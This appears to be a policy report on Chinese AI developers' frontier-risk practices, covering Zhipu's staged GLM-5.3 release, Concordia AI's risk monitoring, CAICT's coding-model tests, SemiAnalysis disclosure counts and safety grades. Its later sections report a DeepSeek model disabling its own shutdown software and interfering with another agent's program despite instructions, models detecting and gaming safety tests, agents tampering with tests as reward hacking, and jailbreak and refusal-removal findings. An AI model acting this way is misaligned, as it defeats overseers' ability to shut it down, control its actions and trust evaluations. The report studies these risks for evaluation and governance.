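Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese company changing a release because of frontier risk. When Zhipu announced the model on August 14, 2026, it gave dual-use risks as its reason for delaying the full release, meaning that the same skills can help both attackers and defenders. Vetted security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings before access widened. Zhipu would publish the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk.

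A Concordia researcher knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch, according to Antipov (2026), *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian trade-press article on Chinese developers.

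The delay could do some good even though the weights would eventually be released, because it gave software maintainers more time to fix security flaws. Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 such flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. But Chinese laboratories were also deliberately tuning open models to be better at cyber tasks, as Axios noted, so Zhipu had itself created part of the risk it was managing.

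The safeguards are less reassuring than the delay. ChinaTechNews lists three: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and a little fine-tuning can remove that kind of protection. Zhipu had also not published a threshold in advance for withholding the weights.

Thirteen days after the announcement, Zhipu released another model in the family, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its weights, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported. Users had already been trying that model under the anonymous name Ox Alpha. Treating the two models differently would make sense if Flash was much weaker at hacking, but the staged release of one model is not evidence that Zhipu has a rule for all of them.

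### Moonshot, DeepSeek and ByteDance

The other company actions that Concordia highlighted in the autumn of 2026 are less informative about frontier risk. On October 29, Concordia reported that Moonshot's Kimi was curbing cyber offence. It is reasonable to infer that frontier risk was a motive, since cyberattack is one of the main dangers in every framework discussed here, but a company might also restrict hacking to avoid legal trouble or abuse of its service.

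Limits on Moonshot's own service do not bind other organisations that host its models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17 and had to stop taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that the company still planned to publish the full weights by July 27 so that other organisations could host and modify the model.

DeepSeek's contribution, which Concordia covered on October 15, is a technical account of how it reduces reward hacking in agents. Researchers who worry about loss of control study reward hacking closely, because an agent that tampers with its software tests instead of fixing the program is pursuing something its developers did not intend. But an agent that fakes its results is also a bad product, so commercial interest would be enough to explain the work, and the frontier-risk motive is again an inference.

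The same issue of the newsletter mentioned "Bytedance's new safety department". TechNode describes the unit, which covers both data and safety, as mainly producing data, and its description includes no frontier-risk motive. ByteDance may well do relevant safety work there, but creating the department is not evidence of it, and Concordia's short heading makes the news sound more important for safety than it was.

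### Research has grown faster than company practice

Published safety research has grown much more than any of this. Concordia counted about 7 Chinese frontier safety papers a month in 2023, 18 a month in 2024 and 57 in April 2026. The last figure covers a single month and may overstate the trend, and AI research as a whole was also growing, but these probably don't explain all of the eightfold rise.

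Company groups wrote only a small share of the papers, and private laboratories were five of Concordia's 24 key groups at the end of 2024. The growth in papers is good evidence that China has more people who know how to test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards. But a university paper cannot show whether Alibaba or Moonshot uses its methods before a release.

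## What model tests and published safety results show

Outsiders can test a released model to measure what it can do and what it refuses to do, even if its developer has disclosed nothing. Concordia began doing this systematically in late 2025, when it launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracked risk in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

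### How test scores become a risk index

Concordia tests each model on two kinds of benchmarks, or standard test sets. Capability benchmarks measure how much the model could help with something dangerous, for example by finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. Safety benchmarks measure how often it refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) and how honest its answers are. Concordia combines the resulting Capability Score and Safety Score into a Risk Index for each domain. The index rises with capability and falls with safety.

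Concordia also identifies a group of models it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model belongs to the group if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, B scores 70 and 60, and C scores 60 and 30. B is excluded because A is more capable and less safe. C belongs to the group, although it is the least capable, because neither of the others has a lower safety score.

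A single index doesn't show which of the two scores has changed. A capable model with good safeguards and a weak model with poor ones can have similar index values, and they may be about equally dangerous when they run only on their developers' servers. But if both can be downloaded, the capable model is more dangerous, because an attacker can remove its refusals far more easily than anyone can make the weak model capable.

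### The first report

The highest risk index that any model had reached rose in all four domains over the year before the report: by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Because this measure tracks the riskiest model to date, it cannot fall, even if most developers improve.

Trends varied among the Chinese model families. The indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then declined in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. American families differed just as much. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every domain, but the index for xAI's Grok models rose sharply in loss of control.

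Newer models are rarely less capable than the ones they replace, so the declines at DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba most likely came from better safety scores. That is good news for people who use these companies' own services, but it means less for downloaded copies.

The individual benchmarks show how uneven the safeguards were.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|
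| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score up from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Top score up from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges | Top score up from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Correcting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% of requests; 35% refused under half |
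| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on resistance to jailbreaks; no Chinese family did, nor did Google's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Open-weight models generally scored about the same as closed ones, except in biology, where they scored notably lower.

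On one of the two biology refusal tests, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful requests, but only 15% did on the other. A model's safety score therefore depends heavily on the choice of test questions, and small differences between developers' scores mean little.

The loss-of-control results need the most caution. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. That is reasonable, but an honest model could still resist being shut down. The 50% rise in this domain, the largest of the four, is based partly on indirect evidence.

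### The two updates of 2026

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on May 29, mainly found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This applies to the platform's developers as a whole, so it does not show a specifically Chinese pattern. Chinese rules may still have helped improve the misuse safeguards. A company that must train its chatbot to refuse forbidden content can use much the same methods for requests about pathogens, but the filing tests do not cover how a model responds to being shut down.

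A separate Chinese test from October 2026 also found that a model interfered with its own shutdown. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations of its behaviour as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several scenarios, including blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced that to 2%.

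The drop to 2% suggests that the model was not trying to survive above all else. Fangcun's researchers attribute the behaviour to a drive to finish the job. An operator can fix this problem with one sentence, but in another long task the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory despite a clear instruction not to interfere.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of its platform at the World AI Conference on July 19, 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of this growth is surely real, since Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models at hacking that same month. But a severalfold rise is hard to reconcile with the first report's benchmarks, because the top scores on two of its three cyber tests were already around 90 out of 100. Harder tests or a new scale probably account for part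 of the increase. A trend line across the two versions is valid only if it includes 2025 models retested under version 2.0.

### What such tests can miss

A developer's defences may sit outside the model. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a forum post on the plans of leading developers, their main protection against misuse is filters that block harmful outputs. Testing the model without these filters makes a company's service look more dangerous than it is. Testing an open-weight model through the company's interface understates its risk, because a downloaded copy lacks the filters.

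*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced an index that distinguishes refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. The index also scores how well models answer harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would do well on refusal rate alone. The model's own refusals are more informative about Chinese developers, since most of them publish their weights.

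Capability scores can be too low or too high. A tester who gives a model no tools, few attempts or poor prompts may miss what a determined attacker could get out of it. Knowledge tests can overstate the danger. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions built PACEbench, a benchmark with several connected machines and working defences. Concordia AI reported in late 2025 that the seven leading models tested on it managed some simple attacks, did much worse on complex networks, and never got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. Those results predate the large gains of 2026, but they show that a score of 88 on a knowledge test does not necessarily mean a model can carry out a successful attack.

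Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the research came from the laboratory Neo Research, which found the same ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Fangcun gave a similar warning about its own DeepSeek results.

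A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that disables shutdown software has done so even if it suspected a test, but good behavior under the same suspicion might not continue in ordinary use. The problem is also worse for tests of loss of control than for tests of capability, where a tester can check directly whether the attack code runs.

### The state's own tester on coding models

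CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has found weak safeguards too. It tested 15 open-source coding models. According to ChinAI's breakdown, nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When it released the full results in November 2025, it warned that coding models could enable autonomous, large-scale cyberattacks.

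The details are worse than the overall ratings suggest. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time under advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted 53.7% of CAICT's requests to rewrite existing code for malicious ends. The overall ratings also cover ordinary malfunctions such as faulty code, so a "medium" rating doesn't reflect misuse alone.

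CAICT mostly publishes its results without naming the models. Readers can see that two of the 15 models were high risk, but not whether Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek made them. The companies can learn from such tests in private, but customers can't use the published results to choose between their models.

In the same report, CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones place more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT has since widened its own scope with version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, released on February 10, 2026, which includes a frontier category covering deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields.

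However, Concordia AI pointed out that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and coding models, and that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark's new version. The first results of 2026 were about agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities also started work in July on a state-led benchmark, whose concerns include data leaks and hallucinations.

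### What developers publish

SemiAnalysis instead measured how often Chinese developers publish safety results of any kind. It covered 857 releases up to September 15, 2026, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. For 31 of them (3.6%), it found a published result that it could match to the specific model. Only nine releases (1.1%) had a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, according to China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report. That leaves 13 releases with some statement about safety but no result for the specific model.

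The companies could have tested privately, as acknowledged in the summary, so a lack of published frontier risk results does not show whether a developer tested. A count of published results also leaves out the tests companies must run for filing, though those mainly concern forbidden content.

Counting all 857 releases also makes the percentage look worse than it otherwise might. That is about 95 releases per company in less than six years, and no company trains that many flagship models, so most must be smaller versions, updates or specialised variants. A developer can reasonably test the largest model in a family without repeating every test on the smaller ones, and in 2021 few people expected safety reports like today's.

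The nine results published by launch are harder to dismiss, because that count does not depend on how many minor models SemiAnalysis included. Nine companies averaged one each in almost six years. Even if all nine were for flagships, most flagships came out without a result that users could read before downloading.

### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on how they manage safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Zhipu a D- with a score of 0.88, Alibaba's cloud division a D- with 0.87, and DeepSeek an F with 0.47. All three failed the risk assessment category. Zhipu and DeepSeek both did worse than in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

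Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, using 37 indicators in six categories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they relied largely on public policies, research, company disclosures and a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing and ignores the survey will therefore get a poor grade.

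The institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, so its standards are demanding, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The reviewers also finished before Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August and put its name to a risk framework in November, both of which would presumably count in its favour.

The index and the SemiAnalysis count both depend heavily on what companies disclose, so their agreement that Chinese developers do badly is weaker confirmation than it seems. Concordia and CAICT tested how models behave, and both found that many models, including Chinese ones, can be jailbroken or help with dangerous requests. Their percentages are not comparable because they used different questions and models. CAICT also ran its tests before Concordia reported better misuse safeguards in 2026, so their findings on safeguards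 do not conflict.

DeepSeek shows that a company can improve its models while telling the public little about how it decides that they are safe. Its models' risk indices had fallen in three domains by late 2025, and Fangcun found DeepSeek's October 2026 model safer than earlier versions in several tests. Between those dates, the company's governance grade dropped to an F.

Outsiders can test these models without the developer's help. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and took no money or special access from the company. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, examined the capabilities, agent security and safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. But such tests usually happen after a model's release. Only the developer, or a tester it gives early access, can find a dangerous capability in time to withhold the weights.
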